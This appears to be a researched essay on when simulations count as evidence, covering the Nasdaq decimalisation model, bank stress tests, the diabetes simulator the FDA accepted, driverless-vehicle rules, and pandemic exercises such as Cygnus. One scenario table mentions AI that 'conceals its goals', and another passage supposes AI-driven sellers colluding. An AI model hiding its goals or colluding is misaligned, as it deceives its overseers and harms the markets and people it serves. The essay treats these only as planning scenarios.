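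Anyone could repeat the calculations to check that the software contained errors, so Nik-Khah's objection does not undermine that finding. The objection matters more for choices on which theory was ambiguous, such as whether to allow package bids, because an economist's judgement could decide the outcome and the public needed to know who was paying for that judgement.

### The Nasdaq model

Until 2001, Nasdaq share prices moved in steps, or ticks, of one-sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents). American regulators wanted to reduce the tick size to one cent, partly because they expected more competition to lower trading costs. From about 1998, a company called BiosGroup built an agent-based model to study how the change would affect the market.

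Outkin (2012) describes the simulation, which he helped build, in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*. It contained one stock, whose true value changed at random. Simulated investors received imprecise information about that value. Some compared this information with the market price, while others mainly followed price trends. The investors traded with simulated market makers, dealers who quote prices at which they will buy and sell. The market makers could see the flow of orders, so they usually knew more than the investors.

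No people took part. The builders wrote some of the agents' strategies by hand and let others develop through machine learning, and the software brought in new strategies when an agent went bankrupt. They adjusted the model to match Nasdaq's statistics on prices and trading volumes. They also had access to confidential records of which market maker had made each trade, so they could reconstruct these dealers' strategies. For some relatively simple strategies, the simulated version was 60–70% accurate.

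A smaller tick makes it cheaper to get ahead of a large order. Suppose a pension fund offers to buy a large number of shares at $20. A trader who wants to buy 1,000 shares before the fund does has to offer at least one tick more, which costs an extra $62.50 with the old tick but only $10 with the new one. If the price then rises, the trader makes a profit. If it falls, the trader may be able to limit the loss by selling to the fund at $20. Outkin calls this kind of strategy parasitic because it takes advantage of other people's orders and adds little to the supply of shares available for trading.

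When the simulated market contained many parasitic traders, a smaller tick made prices less accurate, as measured by the typical gap between the share's price and its true value. Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, compares runs with few and many parasitic traders and concludes that these traders do more damage as the tick shrinks.

The model's builders made six main predictions, which could be compared with real data once Nasdaq had switched to decimal prices. The switch began on 12 March 2001 and finished in April. *Validation*, a chapter of Darley and Outkin's 2007 book on the model, goes through the predictions one by one. Independent evidence comes from *Securities Markets* (2005), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, and from academic research. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* summarises what the exchange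 told the regulator.

| What the model predicted | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Prices would reflect the share's true value less accurately | Outkin reports strong but indirect support; other studies found no decline in several measures of market quality |
| Trading volume would rise, possibly by 15% to 600% | Nasdaq reported a rise of 1%, according to PLANSPONSOR |
| The effect on investors' wealth would be unclear | GAO found lower trading costs for small investors and, in most of its data, for large ones |
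| Market makers would change strategy abruptly | Outkin reports unambiguous support |
| The gap between buying and selling prices might settle on certain values more often | Nasdaq found that quoted prices clustered at certain values |
| Parasitic strategies might become more effective | Nasdaq found more traders stepping ahead of customers' orders; large investors told GAO that they had become less willing to display large orders |

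In his 2019 presentation, Outkin says that five of the six predicted outcomes occurred, but he does not identify the one that failed. It was probably trading volume, because the increase Nasdaq reported was well below the predicted range, even though that range was too wide to be very informative. Share prices were falling at the time, which may have discouraged trading for reasons outside the model.

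Some of the other predictions were hard to get wrong. Almost any outcome would fit the prediction of an unclear effect on wealth, particularly since the simulated effect was not statistically significant. The prediction of abrupt changes in strategy was easier to get wrong. The builders had already found such a change in records from 1997, when Nasdaq halved its tick from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth, so they had some evidence that the simulated dealers adapted as real ones did.

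The prediction about parasitic traders was the most informative for anyone using the model to look for side effects, because it described a mechanism as well as an outcome. GAO reports that the average number of shares displayed at the best Nasdaq prices fell by 68%, from 13,974 to 4,539. It attributes the drop partly to the lower cost of stepping ahead of large orders.

The evidence on the accuracy of prices is much less clear. The builders set the true value of the simulated share, but nobody knows the true value of a real share, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Gibson, Singh and Yerramilli (2003) summarise one study that found no decline in several measures of market quality and another that found fewer orders waiting to trade but no resulting harm to traditional measures of how well trades were carried out. GAO found that prices became less volatile. None of this directly refutes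 the prediction, because a stable price can still be inaccurate, but it gives little support to a general warning that the market would work less well.

The six predictions also omit the clearest benefit of the change, a smaller spread between the best buying and selling prices. *Trade Execution Costs and Market Quality after Decimalization* (Bessembinder, 2003) found that spreads fell substantially. In GAO's sample of Nasdaq shares, the average spread dropped from 17.0 to 5.4 cents. An investor who bought 100 shares and immediately sold them would have lost about $17 before the change and $5.40 after it. Large investors adapted to the smaller number of shares on display by splitting their orders and trading electronically. A regulator who had read only the six predictions would have expected several problems and might have missed the main argument for the reform.

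Even with the real data, we cannot isolate the effect of the smaller tick, because, as GAO points out, electronic trading was growing and share prices had been falling since 2000. Market makers' revenues fell by more than 70% between 2000 and 2004, but the new tick was only one of several causes. Outkin counts the later rise of high-frequency trading as partial support for the model, although faster computers and new trading venues would have encouraged it anyway.

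In 1994, economists noticed that spreads on Nasdaq settled on some values much more often than others, which led to accusations that dealers were colluding. The simulation also produced this pattern, even though its dealers did not collude. One plausible market where this happens is enough to show that the pattern alone could not prove collusion, though the real dealers may still have colluded.

*An application of agent-based modeling to market structure policy* (Collver, 2017) later used such a model to study a real trial of different tick sizes and its effect on market makers' profits. Collver worked for the US securities regulator, but the paper gives his own views.

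### Bank stress tests

Bank supervisors use stress tests to find out whether a bank could absorb heavy losses. They begin with a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment rises and house prices fall. The bank or its supervisor then estimates how many borrowers would stop repaying their loans, how much the bank's investments would lose and how much income it would still earn. The result is a capital ratio:

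capital ratio = (starting capital + income − losses) / risk-weighted assets.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. A bank's risk-weighted assets are its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. In the scenario, it earns €3 billion and loses €7 billion, which leaves €6 billion of capital. Its remaining loans become riskier, so its risk-weighted assets rise to €110 billion. The ratio falls to 6/110, or about 5.5%, which is enough to pass if the pass mark is 5%. With losses of €8 billion, the ratio would be about 4.5% and the bank would fail.

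Bank stress tests simulate the economy and the bank's accounts, and usually no one plays the bank's customers, lenders or rivals. In the European test of 2011, banks calculated their own results using a common scenario and method. They had to assume that the size and composition of their business would not change during the crisis. This assumption made the results easier to compare but ruled out reactions such as selling assets in a hurry.

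The European Banking Authority published the results of its stress test in July 2011. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4% in the crisis scenario, against a pass mark of 5%. That October, the Belgian government agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

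Dexia depended heavily on short-term loans from other financial institutions to finance long-term assets. Those lenders became reluctant to renew their loans as the European debt crisis worsened. Dexia also had to hand over more and more collateral on contracts meant to protect it against changes in interest rates. A bank in this position can run out of cash while its capital ratio still looks healthy. Suppose it owes €30 billion in loans due this week and lenders refuse to renew €20 billion. If it has only €5 billion in cash, it must find another €15 billion within days, however much capital it is projected to have at the end of next year.

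The 2011 test examined whether banks had enough capital, but did not directly test whether they could keep borrowing. Its scenario also left out a default by a eurozone government, although investors were already worried about Greek debt, which Dexia held. The calculation for Dexia could therefore have been correct under the test's assumptions, but the pass was not good evidence that the bank was safe.

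### When firms react to one another

Even a test that covers borrowing can miss a crisis if it examines each firm separately. For example, three investment funds might each plan to borrow €10 million from the same bank, which is willing to lend €12 million in total. Each fund's plan works on its own, but together they are €18 million short. The funds may then have to sell bonds, which lowers prices and causes losses for other firms.

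The Bank of England examined such reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from 2023 to 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and asset managers. The Bank described a sudden shock to financial markets and asked staff at each firm what the firm would probably do. It then combined the answers, worked out how the firms' actions would affect markets and one another, and asked the firms for a second round of responses.

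The exercise showed that some funds expected to borrow more from banks during the crisis than the banks were willing to lend. The Bank also found that many firms would want to sell sterling corporate bonds at the same time, which could make that market seize up. Separate capital tests would have missed both problems, because they arise from mismatches between firms.

The Bank did not intend the exercise as a pass-or-fail test of individual firms or as a forecast. The imagined shock has not occurred, so the firms' answers cannot be compared with a real outcome. Managers may also behave differently when their own money is at risk. But a regulator can act on the conflict between the plans without knowing exactly what each firm would do. For example, it can warn funds not to count on loans that their banks do not intend to make.

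### Stress tests for AI

In 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged financial regulators to run stress tests specific to AI. The committee cannot require them to do so.

An ordinary capital test would be poorly suited to some of the risks of AI trading. It typically projects losses over several years, but if many firms traded with similar AI models, they might all try to sell the same assets within minutes. The Bank of England's system-wide approach is better suited to these risks because it examines what happens when firms act together.

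A human manager can tell the Bank what they would do in a crisis, but a firm's managers may not know how its AI agent would respond to conditions it has never encountered. To find out, the firm would have to connect the agent to a simulated market and observe what it does, much as researchers already do with marketplaces of AI agents. Agents from different firms would also have to trade in the same simulation, because testing them one at a time would not show how they react to each other.

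## When do medicine and road safety accept simulation as evidence?

Developers often have to test a new medical device on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulation in place of animal tests for one kind of device, a system that doses insulin automatically. The agency has since published general guidance on when it will find a simulation credible. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that set conditions for simulated tests of driverless vehicles.

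### Three hundred virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. If they take too little, their glucose stays high and damages their eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over the years. If they take too much, their glucose falls too low (hypoglycaemia), which can quickly become an emergency because the brain runs on glucose and stores only a few minutes' supply. An artificial pancreas is an automated system that combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose.

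Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to test such algorithms. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe how it works ("in silico" means by computer simulation). At its core is a set of equations that track where glucose enters and leaves the blood. In simplified form, the main one is

d*G*/d*t* = *P* + *R* − *B* − *E* − *F*.

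*G* is the amount of glucose in the blood, *P* the liver's production, *R* the glucose arriving from food, *B* the amount the brain and red blood cells use, *E* the loss through the kidneys, and *F* the net flow into tissues such as muscle and fat. Suppose the liver adds 2 mg per kilogram of body weight each minute and a meal adds 5, while the brain and red blood cells use 1 and the other tissues take 3. Blood glucose then rises by 3 mg per kilogram each minute. Insulin slows the rise by reducing *P* and increasing *F*.

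A dose that suits the average person could be dangerous for someone who is very sensitive to insulin, so a safety test needs a varied group of patients. The simulator contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They share the same equations but differ in up to 26 numbers, the most important of which describe how strongly the liver and other tissues respond to insulin.

The researchers also simulated the equipment. A real sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose, and its errors persist from one reading to the next, so they gave the virtual sensor similar faults. They then compared the virtual sensor with 56 real ones worn by 28 patients. About 68.5% of the real sensors' errors were within 10 mg/dl, compared with 66.7% of the simulated errors.

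The simulated patients were based on less direct data. According to *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016), the team fitted the model to 204 healthy people, for whom it had unusually detailed estimates of how glucose moved through the body. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that no reliable equivalent of these estimates existed for people with diabetes. The team assumed that diabetic patients varied as much as healthy people and changed some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production. It then created the simulated children by making the diabetic adults more sensitive to insulin, and the adolescents by making them less sensitive.

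The team checked some consequences of these assumptions against real patients. Kovatchev and colleagues list three checks. The virtual patients reproduced how widely the effect of a unit of insulin varies among children and adults with diabetes. They also reproduced glucose readings from children in a clinical trial and from adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

### What exactly the FDA accepted

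The FDA accepted a simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of insulin-dosing algorithms. In April 2008, it allowed a human trial of one such algorithm based on simulated tests alone.

Kovatchev and colleagues say it would be premature to claim that the simulator had FDA approval, since the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments. Later writers have not always kept to this distinction. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, a paper on another simulator, calls theirs "FDA-approved". Kovatchev and colleagues also say that an algorithm that does well in simulation may still fail in patients. They think simulation can eliminate poor algorithms and test extreme situations before a clinical trial, but cannot replace the trial.

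Dalla Man and colleagues write that the FDA had accepted both the original simulator and its 2013 update only for scenarios with a single meal. Each virtual patient responded to insulin the same way at every meal, but a real patient's response varies, so a simulated week would not have been realistic. In *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the simulator to a full day once they had data on how glucose varies during the day.

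Within these limits, the simulator could run tests that no trial could. In one, Kovatchev and colleagues made a simulated pump jam at full speed and empty its reservoir of 300 units of insulin, more than six days' supply for the average virtual adult. A virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from a normal glucose level to 70 mg/dl, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia, in 37.5 minutes. One with very low sensitivity took more than two hours. Even if these times are wrong by several minutes, an engineer can conclude that an alarm that takes an hour to sound would come too late for some patients.

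The simulator also reproduced a fault that doctors had already seen in patients. One type of algorithm, which adjusts the insulin dose according to how far glucose is from its target, tended to give too much insulin and cause hypoglycaemia a few hours after a meal. An alternative that predicted glucose levels and accounted for announced meals generally avoided the problem. The developers note that a better-tuned version of the first algorithm might also have done better, so the comparison does not show that the whole type is inferior.

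### How the later human trials compared

*Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports on a human trial of an algorithm designed entirely in the simulator. Twenty adults in the United States, Italy and France each spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic. In one session they chose their own insulin doses under a doctor's supervision, and in the other the algorithm took over for 14.5 hours. With the algorithm, episodes of hypoglycaemia at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night spent in the target range rose from 64% to 78%.

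The algorithm worked, which is good evidence that the simulator helped researchers design it. But the trial compared the algorithm with patients' own dosing, and the algorithm could have done better even if the simulator predicted both results badly. To judge the simulator's accuracy, researchers have to compare simulated patients with real ones on the same treatment.

The 2008 version of the simulator produced too few cases of hypoglycaemia, a serious fault because hypoglycaemia is the main danger of giving insulin automatically. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that it was much more frequent in human trials than among the virtual patients.

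Part of the explanation was biological. Once glucose falls below a certain level, insulin becomes more effective at removing it, so a fall can speed up. The 2008 equations left this out. In the 2013 version, the developers multiplied insulin's effect on the tissues by

1 + *r* × risk,

where *r* is a constant and the risk term is zero at normal glucose levels, grows as glucose falls, and stops growing at 60 mg/dl. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it is low, and lowered the virtual patients' average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dl, which brought them closer to the danger zone.

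Visentin and colleagues checked the new version against data from 24 adults who had eaten a dinner and a breakfast on two occasions, which gave 96 records of glucose after a meal. They found that the frequency of hypoglycaemia in the 100 virtual adults now matched these records well. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and it did not cover the virtual children or adolescents. In his thesis, Visentin says that nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data when his project began. This seems to contradict the three checks reported in 2009, unless he meant a comparison in which virtual and real patients received the same meals and insulin, as they did in his study.

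Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton tested a related method on a harder task in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*. They used data from a trial in which patients had used both fully and partly automated dosing. They built a virtual copy of each patient from the data recorded in one mode, switched the copy to the other mode, and compared its glucose levels with the patient's actual levels in that mode.

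In the partly automatic mode, the virtual patients spent 84.89% of the time in the target range, and the real patients 84.31%. In the fully automatic mode, the figures were 76.58% and 77.41%. The researchers used an equivalence test, which a simulation passes only if the data show that any difference is too small to matter clinically. This is more demanding than the usual test, where a small study may find no significant difference because it has too few patients. Four of the five measures passed, including time in range, but time below the range did not. The method was therefore least well supported on the measure where errors are most dangerous, although the failed test does not prove that the simulated figure was wrong.

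### Matching the validation to the cost of error

The FDA's decision in 2008 concerned a single simulator. Ten years later, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a general method for evaluating simulations of medical devices, called V&V 40 after "verification and validation". *In silico trials*, an article on evaluating these simulations, explains that users of the method begin with a question about the device's safety or performance. They then define the context of use, the exact part the simulation will play in answering it.

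The next step is to assess the model's risk. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* describes this as a combination of how much the simulation influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how bad the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. The greater the risk, the more evidence the user needs that the model is credible.

The same diabetes simulator could fall at either end of the scale. The ratings below are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

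| | Low-risk use | High-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of ten algorithms should go on to a trial in a clinic? | Is this algorithm safe for patients to use at home overnight? |
| Context of use | Rank the algorithms by glucose levels after one meal | Provide the main evidence of safety |
| Influence on the decision | Limited, because a supervised trial follows | High, because there is little other evidence |
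| Cost of a wrong answer | The developer wastes time or discards a good algorithm | A patient may lose consciousness or die |
| Validation needed | Tests of the software and a comparison with typical readings after meals | A comparison with real patients' hypoglycaemia over many nights, for every age group that will use the device |

The 2008 version might have been good enough for the low-risk use, since an algorithm that performs badly even with unrealistically stable patients is probably poor. That version would have failed the high-risk test because it underestimated hypoglycaemia. The trial the FDA allowed in April 2008 falls between the two in risk. The simulation had a lot of influence because there were no animal trials, but the patients were in a clinic where staff could treat hypoglycaemia at once.

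Once users know the risk, they use it to set specific requirements. According to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, V&V 40 lists 23 factors to examine, including the quality of the software, the accuracy of the calculations and how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. For each factor, the user defines several levels of rigour and chooses one to suit the risk.

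A model can be valid for one question and not for another, so it matters how closely the tests of a model resemble its intended use. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies the method to a model of the plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. If the model agrees with tests of an existing plate, that is fairly direct evidence that it can predict whether a change such as a different number of holes weakens the plate in a standard bending test. It is much weaker evidence that the model can predict the strength of plates with new shapes.

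The FDA adopted the risk-based approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers. The guidance covers models built on physics or on known biological mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning or AI models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out, so it would not cover a virtual patient driven by a language model. Researchers can check the glucose equation term by term. When the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia, they could find a missing mechanism and add it, but they have no comparable way to examine a language model.

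V&V 40 is also awkward to use for simulated clinical trials. Its language is geared towards laboratory tests of devices, and it assumes that users will validate a model against a single set of real results. A simulated trial may need separate evidence about the device, the patients and the way doctors use the device.

### Simulated roads

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, so developers of automated vehicles simulate them. They often start from a recording of real traffic. The simulator reproduces the road and the other road users' movements, while the developers' software controls one of the vehicles. The developers can then change the recording, for example by making another driver cut in later or more sharply.

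Suppose a slower car pulls in *d* metres ahead and the automated vehicle is closing on it at *v* metres per second. If the brakes take *t* seconds to act, the vehicle needs a deceleration of at least

*a* = *v*²/(2(*d* − *vt*))

to avoid a collision. With a gap of 20 m, a closing speed of 5 m/s and a delay of half a second, that is only 0.7 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. With a gap of 8 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is nearly 17 m/s², far more than ordinary brakes can deliver. By running many combinations, developers can find where the software begins to fail and whether a collision was avoidable at that point.

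The recorded drivers can't react to the new software, because they only repeat what they did on the day. If the software brakes the car earlier than the original driver did, a recorded car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Developers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that react, but then they need evidence that the simulated drivers drive as people do. This is much less of a problem for the replayed diabetes patients, because the equations recalculate each patient's glucose when the insulin dose changes.

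Developers can check the simulated vehicle by repeating the same manoeuvre on a test track and comparing speeds and distances. For example, a simulated car that travels at 20 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 31 m. If the real tyres and brakes manage only 7 m/s², the real car needs 34.6 m, so a simulated stop with 2 m to spare would be a collision on the track. The developers could correct the braking model or require a larger margin in every simulated test. Track tests are much less informative about how other road users behave, because those on the track are usually dummies or hired drivers following instructions.

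The new UN rules require evidence of this kind. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts sets out how authorities approve automated cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries can write the other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

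UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The proposal for the global regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, combines virtual tests with track tests and driving on real roads. Manufacturers have to bring the results together in a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. They must also continue to monitor their vehicles after they go on sale.

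Under the rules, whoever assesses the safety case has to judge whether a simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, says the draft relied on this kind of safety assurance rather than on explicit performance metrics. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

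The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they document the assumptions and limits of their tools and validate those tools against physical tests. V&V 40 follows the same principle, but the behaviour of people around a car is much harder to model than a bone plate.

### What made acceptance possible

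The diabetes simulator was accepted partly because its developers proposed to use it only in place of animal tests, for one type of treatment and one meal at a time. They also had detailed measurements of how the body handles glucose, and each new trial supplied more. Finally, a small, short human trial could quickly reveal mistakes. The first needed 20 people for two sessions of less than a day. This check was especially important because the simulator did underestimate hypoglycaemia. If the treatment had gone straight from simulated tests to unsupervised use at home, some patients might have lost consciousness before anyone found the error.

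Driverless vehicles meet these conditions less fully. Manufacturers can record a great deal of ordinary traffic but few serious crashes. They can check braking cheaply on a track, but the final check takes place on public roads, where a mistake can injure people who never agreed to take part.

The designer of a social rule can also make a narrow claim, such as that a certain schedule of fines reduces collusion among sellers that run on particular AI models. But the other two conditions are usually missing. Undetected cartels leave no records to validate the simulation against. To check the fines, a competition authority would have to impose them on a real market, perhaps for years, while sellers adapted and the market changed in other ways, as happened after Nasdaq switched to decimal prices.

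Social media platforms are an exception, because they can check predictions against their users' behaviour week by week. They also need simulation less, except when even a small trial might harm the people in it.

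## How are emergency plans and safety procedures tested with people in the roles?

Nobody can run a small trial of a pandemic plan, so officials rehearse it. The simplest rehearsal is a policy workshop, where they discuss how the plan would fare in several imagined futures. A tabletop exercise takes them through a single crisis as it unfolds. A wargame adds an opponent who tries to make the plan fail. Each format is closer to a real emergency than the one before, because more of the simulated world responds to what the players do, but each is also harder to repeat.

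### The policy workshop

The *Futures Toolkit* (2024) from the UK's Government Office for Science gives instructions for filling in the windtunnelling grid of policy options and scenarios. A facilitator spends about 20 minutes presenting the scenarios and 10 explaining the policies. Up to 16 participants then split into one group per scenario. For an hour, each group imagines living in its scenario and decides how well each policy would work there. Participants must not change the scenario to rescue a policy they like.

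In the last half hour, the groups combine their verdicts in the grid. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none needs revision. One that works only in some can become a contingency plan, for use if the right conditions arise.

The office's third verdict is "Will not work" in *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* but "redundant" in the *Policy Stress-testing* worksheet (2024) for facilitators. A flood barrier is redundant if the flood never comes, which wastes money, but it does not work if water comes over the top, which can kill people. A group should therefore agree on which meaning it is using before it starts.

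In June 2026, the office published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios that departments can use in such workshops. It updates a set from 2023, for which the team picked five major uncertainties about AI and defined two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. The team discarded the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The new version has six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people use it, job losses and international cooperation. The scenarios leave out any new UK policy so that officials can add their own, and the office does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

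Suppose the government wants to retrain office workers for other office jobs when they lose theirs to AI. The verdicts below are invented to show how the grid works.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and job losses mostly affect junior and routine roles | Robust |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but openly available models spread widely and job losses are considerable | Modify: offer more places |
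| Augmented Growth | Progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear | Robust |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work, and only half of those it replaces find new jobs | Modify: train people for care or construction |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and conceals its goals | Will not work |

The exercise shows that the scheme depends on there being office jobs to retrain for. But another group could reasonably mark Take-Off as "Modify" too, since people in that scenario still find work that needs manual skill or human contact. If each group rates only its own scenario, organisers can't tell how much a rating depends on who was in the group. They could check by giving the same scenario to two groups.

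The office warns facilitators that participants may fall into groupthink or become defensive about policies they favour. It calls a single workshop "rough and ready". New Zealand's government uses the same method, and its guide, *Futures Thinking Wind Tunnelling*, warns of confirmation bias.

The scenarios may also share a mistake, because they generally assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. The office acknowledges that laws, costs or culture could prevent this. A policy could therefore work in all five scenarios and still fail if very capable AI goes largely unused.

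The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed advanced AI would be developed and used only the last three scenarios, which it discussed with clinicians, regulators and other experts. Using only these three focuses the exercise on the most disruptive futures. It cannot show how a plan that depends on rapid progress would fail if progress is slower, such as a plan to train fewer radiologists in the expectation that AI will replace them.

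In a workshop, the scenario also stays the same whatever the policy, so employers in the example can't react to the retraining scheme by dismissing more staff.

### Rehearsing a pandemic

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a situation, asks the players what they would do and then adds complications, such as a hospital running out of beds. Observers note where the plans conflict or nobody knows who is in charge. In a command-post or functional exercise, players do their usual jobs through their usual communication channels, but the patients and supplies are still imaginary.

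The UK held a command-post exercise called Cygnus in October 2016. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, more than 950 people took part over three days, including staff from 13 government departments, the health service, local public services and six prisons. They simulated four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

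The official report on the exercise, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) holds in evidence, judged the command structures sound but said that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. Health care, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Officials relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the written plans. The exercise also raised the question of how much help care homes would need if hospitals moved patients into them to free beds. Hospitals did this in 2020, when the government had still not dealt with the shortage of social care capacity.

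At a meeting on pandemic flu in February 2017, ministers agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for a wider range of pandemics and taking more radical measures against transmission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus, that the country could not cope. The ministers' committee ordered the creation of a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the exercise, but the board's work plan left out all three ideas. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal.

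By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Five months later, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) stated that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and taken forward actions on every one. Both can be true, because officials can work on an action for years without finishing it. The exercise gave false confidence to Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018. He told the inquiry that hearing about the exercise and the board had reassured him that everything was in hand.

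Two former ministers defended the government's priorities to the inquiry, saying that preparing to leave the EU had helped with the pandemic because it gave the government about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy. Officials also learned more about the supply of essential goods. But the board's work was already so far behind that the inquiry thought it would have been late anyway. Some of it was finished, including a draft pandemic bill.

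Even if the government had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, its plans would still have had gaps. The exercise's scenario began too late in the outbreak for players to try to stop the virus spreading, and the organisers had not designed it to test that. No UK exercise before Covid-19 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate local emergency services, took part in Cygnus.

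South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for these measures after real outbreaks of MERS and SARS, which are caused by other coronaviruses, and could expand testing quickly in 2020. Their experience supports the inquiry's view that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had properly followed up its exercises, though the countries differ in many other ways.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States held its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes how 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals spent four days responding to a simulated bird flu that had begun to spread between people. Two tabletop exercises earlier that year had prepared for the August exercise.

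The health department was supposed to lead the response but could not assign tasks to other departments. The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used different information systems, and both briefed the White House, so people were unsure which briefings were official. States did not know how to request supplies. The department estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately. It also warned that the country lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough masks, needles and vaccines, and that imports would not fill the gap.

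The warning about masks proved accurate in 2020. The report was less accurate about federal disaster funds, which it said would probably be unavailable because the relevant law did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In March 2020, the president used that law anyway, and FEMA took over much of the coordination. An exercise can identify a legal obstacle without showing whether politicians will find a way round it in a real crisis.

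HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But the exercise's published report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. US officials had only months to act after the exercise, whereas the British government had more than three years after its own. In those months, US officials might have clarified who was in charge, but they could hardly have built a mask industry.

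Both exercises identified weaknesses that the pandemic then exposed. British exercises had been finding many of the same problems since 2003, which makes the predictions less impressive and suggests that governments needed to fix known problems more than to discover new ones.

The inquiry therefore recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. It also wanted outside experts to act as a "red team" and challenge the design.

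The UK's next large exercise, Pegasus, took place on three days in September and October 2025. A ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025) describes the scenario, a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Players worked through the virus's emergence, its containment and the effort to limit the damage, including the early stage that Cygnus had skipped. The government used early findings in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, but does not plan to publish the full report until winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three days. The government could argue that the three months had not yet begun, because it also planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

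### An opponent who fights back

An enemy or a criminal, unlike a virus, studies officials' plan and looks for its weakest point. In a wargame, a separate team plays this opponent, and umpires or a computer model decide what happens when the two sides' moves conflict.

Organisers may undo a result when the opponent does too well, as they did in the US military's Millennium Challenge 2002. The exercise cost about $250 million and combined live troops with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, and struck first with missiles and small boats. His attack sank 16 American warships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise.

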